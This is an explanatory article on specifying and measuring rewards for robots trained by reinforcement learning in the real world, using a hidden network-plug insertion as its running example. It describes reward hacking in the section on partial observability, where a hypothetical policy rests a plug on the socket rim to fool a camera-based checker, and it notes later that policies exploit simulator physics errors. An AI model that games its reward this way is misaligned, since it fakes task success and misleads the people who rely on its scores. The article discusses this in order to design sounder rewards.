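# Specifying and evaluating rewards for robots that learn in the real world

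## Why a reward function needs the state, and what a robot sees instead

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the outcome, and changes its behavior to get higher scores. Roboticists have used it to teach robots to walk, open doors, stack blocks and plug in cables. The scores come from a reward function, which a person must either write or train another program to compute. In a simulator, writing one mostly means deciding what to reward, because the simulator already stores the position of every object. A physical robot has only cameras, joint encoders and perhaps a force sensor, so someone must find a way to infer the facts the reward function depends on from those readings.

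### Policies, rewards and returns

The rule by which a robot chooses its actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. One attempt at the task from start to end is an execution. At each step t of an execution the robot takes an action and collects a reward r_t, and the learning algorithm searches for the policy π with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The E stands for an average over the many ways an execution can go. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes early rewards count more than later ones.

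A sparse reward gives credit only when the task is done, whereas a dense reward gives credit or a penalty at every step. Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, used both kinds to train a robot arm to insert electrical connectors. Their sparse reward was 1 when a USB connection was live and 0 otherwise. Their dense reward penalized the distance between the gripper and its target position. It also penalized vertical force until the plug was in, then rewarded pressing down. Dense rewards guide the algorithm in the first hour, when random motion almost never seats a plug, but they require a measurement at every step.

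In the standard theory the reward is a function R(s, a, s′) of the state s before an action, the action a, and the state s′ after it. The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that the task and its future course depend on. The robot receives something poorer, an observation, which is what the sensors report at one moment. Where observations do not determine the state, the situation is one of partial observability, and its usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, write it out for a soccer-playing robot with eight ingredients:

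- the sets of possible states, actions and observations;
- a transition function T, which gives the chance of each next state after an action;
- an observation function Ω, which gives what the sensors report in each state;
- the reward function R;
- a distribution over starting states, and the discount factor γ.

In this model, the policy uses the history of observations and actions, while the reward function R uses the states themselves. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) explains in its problem setup that because nobody can read the state, the robot trains on a synthetic reward that approximates the true one. The true reward is the value of the intended function at the actual state, and on a real robot it may remain unknown.

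### A plug, a socket and a gripper in the way

Take a robot arm that must push the plug of a network cable into a socket. The plug has a plastic latch that should click shut. There is one camera, and as the plug nears the socket the gripper blocks the camera's view of both. In a simulator an engineer could write the reward in a few lines, here with made-up thresholds:

```python
def reward(state, action, next_state):
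    tip = pose_in_frame(next_state.plug_tip, next_state.socket)
    deep    = tip.depth >= 0.011                         # metres
    aligned = tip.sideways <= 0.0005 and tip.tilt <= 2.0  # metres, degrees
    latched = next_state.latch_angle <= 1.0              # degrees from closed
    return 1.0 if deep and aligned and latched else 0.0
```

Working simulators contain code like this. In the robot simulator ManiSkill, *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.peg_insertion_side* converts the position of a peg's head into the coordinate frame of the hole, then checks that the head has come at least to within 15 mm of the hole's center along the axis and that its sideways offset is no larger than the hole's radius. The dense version of the reward gives up to 1 for reaching the peg, 1 for grasping it, up to 3 for lining it up, up to 5 for inserting it, and a flat 10 on success. All of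 this relies on exact poses, meaning positions and orientations. The user can choose not to give the policy the poses of the peg and the hole, leaving it camera images and the pose of its own gripper, but the reward code still uses the exact poses.

(Exact poses do not guarantee a correct reward. The ManiSkill test sets no limit on the far side, so a peg held behind the box, in line with the hole, would pass. That is a gap in the specification, and better sensors would not close it.)

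A real robot has to measure or estimate the inputs to each line of the plug function. The first line needs the poses of the plug and socket. Joint encoders give the pose of the gripper, and careful calibration can give the pose of a socket that never moves. The plug's pose is harder to get, because the plug can tilt or slide between the fingers, and the one camera that might show this is pointed at the back of the gripper. People who want these poses build equipment to get them. The policy in *Integrating Model-based Control and RL for Sim2Real Transfer of Tight Insertion Policies* (2025) takes both poses as input. The simulator provides them directly, but on the real robot a visual tracker has to supply them. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) describes what a vision system for a cable connector can involve: one program reconstructs depth from a stereo camera, another fits a CAD model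 of the connector to the result, and a final camera-guided step lines up the connector's clip with its latch.

The depth test is a threshold on one coordinate, so any error in the pose directly affects the reward, and there is little room for error. Schoettler and colleagues had a simple hand-written controller that seated one type of connector in every trial, but its success rate fell to 44% when the goal position was off by up to a millimeter. From most angles, a plug resting on the rim of a socket also looks much like a plug inside it. For its plug task, *ReTrace* (2026) uses three cameras that cover the workspace and a fourth close to the socket, and its success criterion explicitly excludes pins that hover above the holes. In *Contact Harness*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) count an insertion only when the connector reaches its mechanical limit, even if the plug looks seated in the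 camera image.

With the view blocked, force is the best remaining evidence for the alignment test. But a sideways force can come from either a crooked plug or a cable snagged on the edge of the table.

The latch test is the hardest of these to carry out on a real robot. A simulator stores the latch as a joint with an angle, but nothing on an ordinary robot arm measures that angle. One option is to drop the condition, as *Event2Reward* (2026) does in its memory-module task, where the module must be fully inserted and seated but the retaining clips need not engage. This definition works for an experiment, but a technician would not consider the module installed until the clips engaged.

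### Where hidden state comes from

Occlusion is the most familiar reason a robot can't see the full state. *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning* (2026) lists it among the core challenges of insertion, along with precise positioning and friction. The robot's own hand can block the camera, and so can other objects. When a robot inserts flat flexible cables, neighboring circuit components often block the view, according to *Memory-updated-based Framework for 100% Reliable Flexible Flat Cables Insertion* (2025). Extra cameras help only if one of them shows whether the task condition holds.

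Even an unobstructed image does not show contact forces. Shan and colleagues give their robot a six-axis measurement of force and torque at the wrist, but they point out that it gives only the size and direction of the load and cannot pinpoint the contact. To distinguish an intended contact from a collision, the robot has to combine a rise in force with knowledge of what it was trying to do at that moment.

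An internal condition, such as whether a latch is closed, lies inside an object or barely changes its pose. Rewards computed from poses miss such conditions even in simulation. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of cleanliness, which requires separate evidence, whereas poses are enough to determine the distance between two objects.

Some evidence is also very brief, such as the short burst of stored energy released when a latch snaps shut. To compare how well different sensors detect it, Kumar, S and colleagues (2025), in *A Coordinated Dual-Arm Framework for Delicate Snap-Fit Assemblies*, recorded about 500 insertions at 100 readings a second and trained the same small network on each of seven signals. The network found 84% of the snaps from joint velocities, 63% from a contact microphone, and 54% from a load cell measuring sideways force. These figures overstate how well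 the sensors would do in live use, because the researchers had cut the recordings by hand so that each snap fell inside the network's window. The same networks were inconsistent on a continuous stream. A detector designed for live use caught the click of a USB-C plug in 13 of 15 trials on one arm and in 8 of 15 on a second arm with more friction in its joints.

An ordinary camera does even worse, since at 30 frames a second it takes one picture every 33 milliseconds, and according to Shan and colleagues, changes in contact happen over tens of milliseconds. If the robot misses the click, a photograph taken a minute later won't show that the latch is closed, even though it still is. The robot needs a record of the click or a new test, such as a gentle tug on the cable.

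### Hidden state costs a policy performance and gives a reward a different task

Under partial observability, the policy must act without access to the state, and somebody must compute the reward without it too. Discussions of partial observability often treat these two problems as one.

Policies can cope with hidden state by using memory, moving to get a better look, or feeling their way. The insertion policy in *InsertAnything* (2026) receives an inaccurate estimate of where the hole is and searches for it using the force at the robot's fingertips. After training on one simulated task, it succeeded in 95.0% of attempts across eight new real-world tasks. All of its training took place in simulation, where the reward could use exact poses, so only the policy had to deal with hidden state.

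Gao and colleagues show how much memory can matter. Their small humanoid robot often loses sight of the ball while dribbling it toward a goal. They tested each policy from five ball positions and allowed four minutes per goal. The policy with a learned memory of the ball's likely position scored every time, one with a simpler memory scored 80% of the time, and one that reacted only to the current observation never scored. The test was small, but results were similar in simulation, with 330 attempts at each checkpoint. Average success after the early part of training was 79%, 64% and under 1%, respectively. The policy without memory performs badly here, but it is still being trained on the right objective.

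An error in the reward can be harmless too, if it is of the right kind. Suppose a program checks the end of each execution, wrongly approves a failure with probability f, and wrongly rejects a success with probability m, regardless of what else happened. A policy that truly succeeds in a share p of executions then earns an average score of

f + (1 − f − m) p

As long as f + m is below 1, this score rises with p, so the policy that scores highest is the best one. The noise only increases the number of executions needed.

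Partial observability breaks the condition "regardless of what else happened", because errors are concentrated in states that look alike. In the example of the plug behind the gripper, suppose the checker works from the camera image. It rejects a plug that is visibly crooked but approves one resting straight on the rim, because in the image it looks the same as a seated plug. Policy A pushes firmly, seats the plug in 80% of executions and jams it at a visible angle in the rest, so it scores 0.8. Policy B sets the plug straight on the rim and stops, so it scores 1.0 without ever completing the task. A learning algorithm that discovers both will converge on B, and more training will only make B more reliable. Each approval of B is a false positive, a failed execution that the reward counts as a success. B's behavior is reward hacking because it raises the computed reward without achieving the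 intended task.

*Rewarding DINO* (2026) computes a reward from images and acknowledges that such a reward is not a function of the state, since two identical images get the same score even when the hidden part of the scene differs. The reward therefore loses the theoretical guarantee of potential-based shaping, a standard method of adding dense rewards without changing which policy is best. The paper notes that its two cameras usually showed the whole scene in simulated tests. It adds that a model with memory, or one that observes the whole execution, could restore the guarantee by scoring a belief, which is a probability distribution over states given the observations and actions so far.

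Giving the policy a better memory does not correct errors in the reward. The soccer robot's reward included a bonus of 10 for a goal, computed from the ball's estimated position, and Gao and colleagues warn that this estimate can produce false positives. They turned off the reward for progress whenever the robot had lost track of the ball, and they counted real goals separately from the training reward.

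### When one sensor is enough, and when the reward can be absent

A reward function does not need the full state if the reward depends only on a quantity that a sensor measures directly. For example, if the task is to pick up any object from a bin, the width between the gripper's fingers after they close is nearly enough to determine the reward, and the gripper's encoder measures that width. If the task specifies which object to pick up, the width is not enough because it does not identify the object.

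Schoettler and colleagues used a live USB signal as the reward for connecting a cable, and they call it the exact true reward for that task. It works no matter how much the gripper blocks the view. USB was the only one of their three connectors for which they could detect the connection automatically. The signal measures only connection, so if the task also requires a closed latch, a plug that makes contact without clicking in would pass.

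A reward function is needed to train a policy and judge the result, but not to run the trained policy. The reward can therefore use things that the finished robot will never have, such as a second camera, a wired socket, a simulator or a person. Human labeling is still common. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used success labels entered by hand for training in its real-robot plug and USB experiments, and in *Event2Reward* a human operator decides whether each insertion succeeded. If a robot has to score itself on the job, for example to keep learning after deployment or to decide whether to try again, the reward can use only what is available to the robot there.

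The final test should use a separate measurement from the reward. If the camera-based checker from the plug example is used for both, policy B also scores 1.0 on the final test, and nobody notices the problem until a cable falls out.

### The options as researchers listed them around 2020

By the end of the 2010s, robots could learn policies directly from camera images, which was supposed to spare engineers from building a separate vision system. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that a hand-written reward still needed either that vision system or extra sensors around the robot, and the sensors had to be set up again for each new task.

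Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, listed three existing ways around the problem: a full computer vision system, rules of thumb that extract a reward from pixels, and instrumentation, meaning sensors added to the workspace or to objects so that the reward can be measured. They found many of these "manual and tedious" and preferred a fourth, in which a user supplies pictures of the finished task, a network learns to tell them apart from pictures of failures, and its output becomes the reward. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) reviewed their own projects in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* and produced an overlapping list, which added goal images used for planning and rewards learned from demonstrations, human labels or human preferences. Together, the two lists give a practitioner five choices, and the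 plug tests each of them differently.

| Option | Example from the time | What the hidden plug demands |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentation | A motion sensor on a door and its handle | A circuit for the contacts and a switch for the latch |
| Full vision system | Detecting objects and computing the reward from them | A pose accurate to under a millimeter, from a blocked view |
| Rule of thumb | Gripper width, or comparing images with and without the object | Gripper height after the push, which is wrong if the plug has slipped |
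| Goal image | A picture of the desired final scene | A picture that shows more than the back of the gripper |
| Learned reward | Training on examples, labels or preferences | Labels from someone who knows whether the latch closed |

Ibarz and colleagues doubted that sensors, rules of thumb or goal images would extend to every task, and they considered learning rewards with little human supervision unsolved in general. The main change since then is in the last row. *Physical AI* sorts today's rewards into functions of measured state, judgments fitted to examples, and pretrained models, and the last group has grown fastest. It includes reward models, which are learned functions, often shared across many tasks, that score a robot's behavior from observations and usually an instruction. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) catalog 114 methods of this kind in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model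 Era*. They also ran 27 evaluators on videos of real robots. Some videos lacked the decisive view, and no evaluator signaled that it was missing.

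## Making the state known with added sensors or a simulator

When the gripper blocks the camera's view of a plug, a circuit wired through the socket can still detect contact. Engineers who want the true reward, or something close to it, can add sensors like this until they can measure every quantity in the reward function. Or they can train the robot in a simulator, where the reward code reads the state directly, and then move the policy to a real robot.

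### A motion sensor on a door

Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, trained two robot arms to pull a door open by hooking its handle. They attached a motion sensor to the back of the door to measure its orientation. Their reward had three terms, lightly rewritten here:

r = −c₁ d(h, e) + c₂ [d(q_open, q_closed) − d(q_open, q)] − c₃ ‖u‖²

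The c's are weights and d measures distance. The first term penalizes the distance between the gripper's position e and the handle's position h. The second is zero when the door is closed and grows as the door's orientation q approaches its open value. The third discourages large motor commands u.

Joint encoders give e. The handle position h is a constant, which works only because the researchers never moved the door. Only q required new hardware. The learning curves show the reward staying near zero for a while partway through training, because the robots had learned to put the hook near the handle but not to pull. The hardware was worth adding because waiting at the handle would have maximized the reward without the second term, which depends on q. Using both terms, the two arms learned the task in about 2.5 hours, and the final policy opened the door in 20 out of 20 trials.

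The policy also received q as an input, so the trained robot still needed the sensor on the door in order to open it.

### Scales and hot water

Schenck and Fox (2016), in *Guided Policy Search with Delayed Sensor Measurements*, put a scale under a bowl and trained a robot to pour a set amount of water from a cup. The algorithm minimized a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The cost was based on a state of four numbers: the angle of the wrist, the grams still to pour, the latest change in that amount, and the grams left in the cup. The scale supplied the last three, although a person had to fill the cup with a known amount before each attempt. The robot made 500 pours of 25 seconds each, which took about three and a half hours excluding refills. After training, it poured within 10 g of the target from every starting amount.

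The scale's built-in filter delayed each reading by half a second to a second, and the water also took time to fall, so a robot that stops tilting the cup when the scale shows the target has already poured too much. Schenck and Fox therefore gave the policy several recent states instead of only the latest one.

A scale also responds to forces other than the weight of the water. A robot free to move its whole arm could press on the bowl and get the reward for pouring. Schenck and Fox's robot could not, because they fixed its wrist over the bowl and let it control only the tilt of the cup. Anyone who adds a sensor for a reward should check what else the robot could do to change the reading.

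In another pouring project, *Visual Closed-Loop Control for Pouring Liquids*, Schenck and Fox (2016) used a thermal camera to produce training labels and did not use a reward. They heated water to about 93°C so that it stood out in the thermal image, labeled the hot pixels as water, and trained a network to find the same pixels in ordinary color images. A second network estimated the volume in the container, and a conventional controller used that estimate to set how fast the cup tilted. Over 30 pours, the robot missed its target by 38 ml on average.

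The finished system needed neither hot water nor the thermal camera, but preparing it was laborious. The camera was expensive, and the researchers had to align it with the color camera by shining a spotlight on a checkerboard fixed to a metal sheet. Using a scale, they also found that the thermal method overestimated the volume in all three containers, so they had to correct the labels for each container separately. They expected the water-detecting network to fail in other environments.

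Researchers still use scales this way. In *FlowVLA* (2026), a robot learns from human demonstrations to pour water, brine and cooking oil. A scale under the receiving container provides supervision after each recorded pour and measures the final result. The deployed policy relies on cameras and a wrist force sensor and has no access to the scale.

### Motion capture and a cube with sensors inside

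OpenAI used added sensors mainly to give a policy its inputs. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) had a humanoid robot hand turn a block to a requested orientation. The hand sat in a cage with 16 motion-capture cameras, which tracked markers on the fingertips and, in one of two setups, on the block. In the other, a network estimated the block's pose from three ordinary cameras. The team wanted to avoid markers on the object because they are feasible only in a lab, where someone can put them on everything the robot handles. The rewards all came from simulation, so motion capture was never used to score the real hand.

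A Rubik's cube is harder to track than a block because each of its six faces can turn. For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI started with a commercial cube that sends its state over Bluetooth. The cube measured face angles only in steps of 90°, so the team rebuilt the inside to get finer readings. The rebuilt cube let them work on the control policy before their vision model could measure face angles. They also used it in some later experiments to test the policy without the vision model's errors in those angles. Even a team that plans to remove a sensor can use it to find out which part of the system is failing.

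### Why the work starts again with every task

None of these sensors would help with another team's task. Zhu and colleagues also point out that researchers add equipment for purposes other than measuring the reward. One project they cite used a second robot to pick up balls the first had dropped, so that training could continue.

Making the state known can shorten training. In a simulated test, Zhu and colleagues had a robot hand move an object to a target pose. Training took about 200,000 samples with a reward computed from the object's true pose, and about 700,000 with a reward learned from examples of the goal.

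A test socket wired for the network plug would not work for a USB plug. A factory that inserts the same connector all day can spread the cost of wiring over thousands of insertions, but a household robot handles many objects that nobody has wired. Schenck and Fox thought that even calibrating every container with a scale would be too demanding in a home. Mohammedalamen and Bowling similarly doubt that installing a sensor for every houseplant is worthwhile (*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, 2025).

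### When the robot can see its reward only some of the time

A home might still have moisture sensors in a few pots, or an owner who gives feedback in the evening. The plants need water whether or not anyone is measuring. A monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, is a model of this situation with two parts. The environment has its own states, actions and reward r_env, as usual. The monitor, which controls what the robot learns about that reward, has states, actions and a reward r_mon of its own. Its state might be whether a sensor is switched on, and its reward is often a cost for using the sensor. At each step the robot receives

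r_seen = r_env or ⊥

where the symbol ⊥ means that the reward is unobservable. It is not a number, and in particular it is not zero. The robot's objective is still to maximize the expected sum of all rewards, including those it never sees:

E[ Σ γᵗ (r_env + r_mon) ]

In a POMDP the robot cannot fully observe the state, whereas in the basic Mon-MDP it observes the state but not always the reward. A robot inserting the plug has both problems.

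Software that logs rewards should store an unseen reward (⊥) as missing rather than record it as zero or discard the step. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tried all three approaches in a simulated room where a robot waters plants and can see its reward for a penalty of 0.2 per step. When they replaced unseen rewards with zeros, the robot never stopped taking the penalty. When they discarded the unseen steps, it took the penalty every time it watered a plant. The best method trained a reward model on the steps where the reward was visible and used its predictions everywhere else. That robot soon stopped taking the penalty and kept watering correctly.

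Hidden rewards also disrupt exploration. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right. The robot starts near the left end and sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. Many exploration methods are optimistic: they assume an untested option is excellent until a reward shows otherwise. An optimistic robot takes the left coin because it is closer, receives ⊥, has no reason to lower its estimate, and takes the left coin again. It never pushes the button because it already knows about the penalty.

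The best policy is to collect the large coin without touching the button, but the robot has to push the button during training to learn this. For the plug, the equivalent might be carrying the connector to an inspection camera after each insertion, which is worth doing only during training.

In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) handle this by alternating between two kinds of episode. In some, the robot looks for rewards it has never seen. In the rest, it tries to earn as much as possible while assuming the worst about any reward still unseen. Suppose one path leads to a snake, a second to gold, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the robot can never observe what the third path yields. The robot takes the gold, which may not be the best choice but has the best guaranteed outcome.

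Their algorithm beat the previous best method on 43 of 48 small benchmarks and matched it on the other five. They also proved a limit on how many steps the robot can spend performing noticeably worse than this cautious target. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of observing a reward. A sensor that works one time in twenty could therefore make learning about twenty times slower than one that always works. In one test, the algorithm needed 30% fewer steps when the researchers specified in advance how the monitor worked. People who install sensors could often supply this information, since they usually know where and when the sensors work.

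When a robot can't see some of its rewards, predicting them with a reward model can sometimes work better than assuming the worst about them. Mohammedalamen and Bowling made rewards visible in only the left half of a room, and the robot still learned to water plants in the right half because they looked the same as those on the left. When the researchers then put cacti in the right half, with a hidden penalty for watering them, the robot watered the cacti about as often as the other plants.

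To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward models on the visible half. At each update, they drew ten of the models at random and improved the policy using the one that gave it the lowest score. In a room with several unfamiliar kinds of plant, this cut the watering of those kinds to about one-fifth to two-fifths of the previous rate, except for two kinds that the robot had never watered. The robot kept watering the familiar plants.

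All of these experiments took place in small simulated worlds. The theory also assumes a truthful monitor, which returns either the correct reward or ⊥. It therefore covers missing rewards but not false ones, such as those given when a camera-based checker approves a plug resting on the rim of the socket.

### Reading the reward from a simulator

In a simulator, the reward code can use the exact state while the policy receives only what a real robot's sensors could provide, as in ManiSkill's peg task. After training, the engineer copies the policy to the robot, which needs no reward to act.

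Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their block-turning hand in a simulator, where the block's orientation was known. Their reward at each step was the reduction in the angle between the block's orientation and the desired one, with a bonus of 5 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block. A cluster of 384 machines generated about two years of simulated experience per hour.

The simulator's state can also help train the critic, a second network that many reinforcement learning algorithms use to predict the return from the current situation. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes that action more likely. The algorithm needs the critic only during training, so the critic can use information that the finished robot will lack. In OpenAI's system, the policy received the fingertip positions, the block's position, and the rotation still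 needed. The critic also received the joint angles and the velocities of the joints and the block. Lecture slides from Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* (2026) describe a similar arrangement for a humanoid robot, in which only the critic receives the forces on the robot's hands. When the policy works from camera images, the critic can use the exact poses of the objects in them.

Giving the critic more information does not change what the policy observes. If a latched plug and an unlatched one produce identical observations, the policy has to treat them identically. A reward that includes the true latch angle can still train the policy to do something useful, such as always giving the plug a second firm push. A reward computed from the camera image could not train this behavior, because the second push would not change the image.

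A simulator never matches the real world exactly, so Andrychowicz and colleagues trained on many randomized versions of it. They varied friction by up to 30% and the masses of the block and the hand's parts by up to 50%. They also added sensor noise and delays, and sometimes froze a marker's position to imitate the motion-capture system losing track of it. The policy had a memory, so it could adapt as it learned how heavy the block was or how fast a finger moved.

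### AlphaNIST: twenty assembly tasks with one binary reward

Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaNIST*, show how far a simple reward can go when the simulator supplies the state. They trained a simulated robot arm on a standard board from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, with 20 assembly tasks involving pegs, gears, nuts and electrical connectors. The reward for all 20 was

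r = 1[distance to assembled pose < 1 mm] − c (‖a‖² + ‖q̇‖² + ‖τ‖²)

The first part is 1 when the piece is within a millimeter of its fully assembled pose and 0 otherwise. The rest is a small penalty on the size of the actions a, joint velocities q̇ and joint torques τ, and does not depend on progress.

A reward this sparse would normally give a robot little to learn from at first, but a simulator can start an episode in any state. The team stored a large set of starting states, including loose parts, parts already in the gripper, and partly finished assemblies. According to the *AlphaNIST* project page, starting near the end lets the robot practice finishing an assembly before it can do the whole task. If the robot's recent success rate from a starting state is p, the program picks that state with a probability proportional to √(p(1 − p)) plus a small constant, so it most often picks states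 from which the robot succeeds about half the time.

The researchers compared this reward with a denser one that also rewarded moving the gripper close to the part and turning the part to the right angle. They tried both rewards with a single policy for all the tasks and with a separate policy for each task.

| Reward | One policy for all 20 tasks | 20 separate policies, average |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 98.2% success | 81.4% success |
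| Binary plus credit for reaching and aligning | 17.8% success | 78.3% success |

With the binary reward, the single policy did better than the 20 separate policies and used 410 GPU-hours, while they used about 16,100. The separate policies almost never succeeded at three tasks whose small parts were hard to pick up.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards did so badly in the shared policy because they favored different partial solutions for different shapes. The comparison covers only one set of extra rewards and weights, and the gap narrowed with more computing power. In the largest runs, which used four times as many simulated robots, the policy reached 77.4% with the extra rewards and 97.4% with the binary reward.

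The team also trained policies to assemble several parts in one episode. The policies received a reward only when every part was in place. The success rate fell from 99% with one part to 84% with ten. Nobody told the robot what order to use. In one run it pulled a distant USB connector closer, inserted a rod, and then went back to the connector.

AlphaNIST used the exact state only to compute the reward and choose starting states, and did not give it to the critic. The policy and the critic both received the robot's own state and point clouds, which are sets of 3D points on the surfaces of the robot, the part and the place where the part fits.

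These results all come from simulation. The researchers have not yet tested whether the policies can cope with perception errors, delays, or differences between simulated and real contact. They plan to try the policies on a physical board. If the policies transfer without further training, nobody will have to measure the reward there. Like other rewards based on pose, this one would not detect an open latch on a connector that was otherwise in position.

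### Should robots learn in simulators or in the real world?

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), Kyle Vedder argues that reinforcement learning for robots should move into simulators. He compares robot learning with language models, which first learned by imitating text and then improved through reinforcement learning on tasks with scored outcomes. He thinks robot learning is still in the imitation stage, that imitation alone will not make robots reliable, and that having people correct the robot by hand for every new task is untenable. He concludes that reinforcement learning has to come next, and he is highly confident that the winning approach will be "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", in which engineers rebuild real scenes in a conventional simulator, train the policy there, and return it to the robot.

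Rebuilding the scene in a simulator would make many rewards easier to compute, but the rebuilt scene contains only what somebody has modeled. A 3D scan of a network socket and plug captures their surfaces but not the spring in the latch. The reward function can't use the latch's angle until an engineer adds the latch as a moving part. The engineer no longer has to wire sensors into the socket but has to model it instead, and each new connector needs another model.

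*From Generalists to Specialists*, by Zhang and Anwar, argues for reinforcement learning on real robots. It lists simulation and human videos among the substitutes for expensive real-world demonstrations, and says that these substitutes rarely provide detailed information. Training on a real robot also gets the physics right automatically.

Course notes for Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* express the difference in physics as two functions that predict the next state x from the current state and the robot's command u:

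simulated: x_{t+1} = f_sim(x_t, u_t, e)
real: x_{t+1} = f_real(x_t, u_t)

Here e stands for parameters such as mass. Randomizing e helps if some setting makes the simulator behave much like the real world. It helps less when the simulator leaves out an effect. Andrychowicz and colleagues' simulator turned the hand's joints directly instead of pulling on tendons, and it treated all contacts as rigid. They wrote that such effects, including soft contact, are difficult or impossible to model in a rigid-body simulator. They also withheld the hand's touch readings from the policy, because the readings depended on temperature, air pressure and the shape of the contact in ways that were hard to simulate. Losing touch readings would be a serious problem for the plug task when the gripper blocks the view.

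A policy can also exploit errors in the simulator's physics to earn reward, even when the reward is measured perfectly. Zhang, Akinola and colleagues limited joint speeds and torques to realistic values partly to prevent this, but such limits do not correct errors in simulated friction or contact.

Policies trained in simulation have worked on real robots in some tests but not in others. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*, three AI agents all solved a pushing task in simulation, but two failed on real hardware. The researchers blamed friction, the robot's dynamics and the way objects moved. Three agents are a small sample, however, and the simulation-trained policy in *InsertAnything* transferred well.

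On this evidence, simulation is most promising for rigid parts of known shape. It is riskier when success depends on a latch, a cable or a liquid, because the simulated reward is not much use until an engineer has modeled that behavior accurately. In either case, someone still has to check whether the real plug is seated. They could test a policy trained in simulation on a single socket fitted with a contact circuit and a latch switch, without wiring the sockets where the robot will eventually work.

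## Estimating the state, and scoring an uncertain estimate

Wiring a contact circuit into every socket a robot meets is impractical. An engineer who wants a reward written in terms of the state can instead keep the formula from the simulator and replace the exact values with estimates. These come from a state estimator, a program or network that infers quantities such as object poses from sensor data. Any error in the estimates passes into the reward. The damage depends on the size of the error and, even more, on whether it repeats from one reading to the next.

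### From camera images to a reward

Computing a reward from an image usually takes four steps. A detector finds the object and draws a box around it. A segmentation program marks the object's pixels. Depth readings turn those pixels into 3D points, and another program uses these to work out the object's position and perhaps its orientation. A formula then compares the result with the goal.

Engineers used to build most of this by hand for each object. *OV-PEAR* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how older systems compared the camera image with views rendered from a stored 3D model, or matched small features of its shape, and often refined the result by aligning the model with the measured points. These methods can be fast and accurate when the engineer has a good model and the camera has a clear view, but they work much less well on a cluttered bench of unfamiliar parts.

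Pretrained networks have taken over the first two steps. Mendonca, Panov and colleagues (2024), in *Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL*, used them to train four-legged Spot robots with arms to move chairs, stand up a long-handled dustpan and sweep a paper bag into a target area. A person types the name of the object, a detector that accepts text draws the box, and a segmentation network marks the pixels. For a chair, the program takes the center and heading of the resulting point cloud and computes

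r = −x + e^(−x) + e^(−10x) + e^(−w) + e^(−10w)

where x is the distance from the goal position and w is the error in heading. The −x term rewards progress from far away, and the exponentials add more as the chair gets close.

The detectors still needed some manual adjustment. The prompt that worked for the dustpan was "red broom". The paper bag changed shape so much that the researchers listed eight possible names for it, including "envelope" and "street sign", and accepted detections with a confidence as low as 0.1. They also discarded detections in impossible places, because the detector often picked out chairs outside the robot's pen.

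The dustpan posed a problem similar to the hidden plug's, because the detector could not find the dustpan in any camera image while the robot was handling it. Mendonca and colleagues therefore gave a penalty of 0.1 at each step and measured the dustpan only after the robot had let go, when they gave a reward of 10 if the handle stood high enough. The same approach would work for part of the plug task. The robot would release the plug and withdraw the gripper before the camera took a picture. The picture would show a plug resting on the rim if the camera could see the gap, but it would not show an open latch.

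The trained policies succeeded about 80% of the time on average, but success was computed from the same estimates as the reward, so the evaluation would have missed any error the two shared. A chair episode counted as a success if the reward exceeded 1 at any of up to 16 steps, so a noisy estimate at a single step could make an episode pass. The printed formula also lets a good heading make up for a bad position. If x is in meters, a chair facing exactly the right way scores above 1 even when it is 1.2 meters from its goal.

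### How accurate are pose estimates?

For a plug, the estimate must include the full pose and be much more precise than for a chair. Training a network to estimate poses takes many images labeled with the exact pose, which a simulator can produce automatically. For its robot hand that turned a block, OpenAI trained a camera-based pose estimator on rendered images of that one block. Newer systems can estimate the poses of objects that were not in their training data.

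One of the best-known pose estimators is *FoundationPose* (2023), which can work with or without a CAD model. *RGBTrack* (2025), which builds on it, describes the steps. After a detector has found the object, the program starts from several rough guesses at the pose. A network repeatedly compares a rendering of the object in each guessed pose with the real image and adjusts the guess. A second network ranks the adjusted guesses, and the program keeps the best. The first estimate takes about 1.3 seconds. After that, the program only refines the previous pose, which it can do about 32 times a second. This is fast enough to compute a reward at every step, but since each estimate starts from the last one, a mistake can persist over many frames.

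Tang and colleagues compared several estimators on unfamiliar objects such as bottles, snack packages and glasses in 15 cluttered scenes. *FoundationPose* misplaced object centers by 12.56 cm on average, and SAM-6D by 6.95 cm. The team's own method generates a 3D model of the object from an image and corrects it with depth readings. Its position error was 2.88 cm with one camera view and 1.28 cm with four, and its orientation error with four views was still 13 degrees. The scenes were difficult and the team ran the competing systems itself, so these figures are not a general ranking. Even the smallest position error is several times too large for a plug with a tolerance of a few millimeters.

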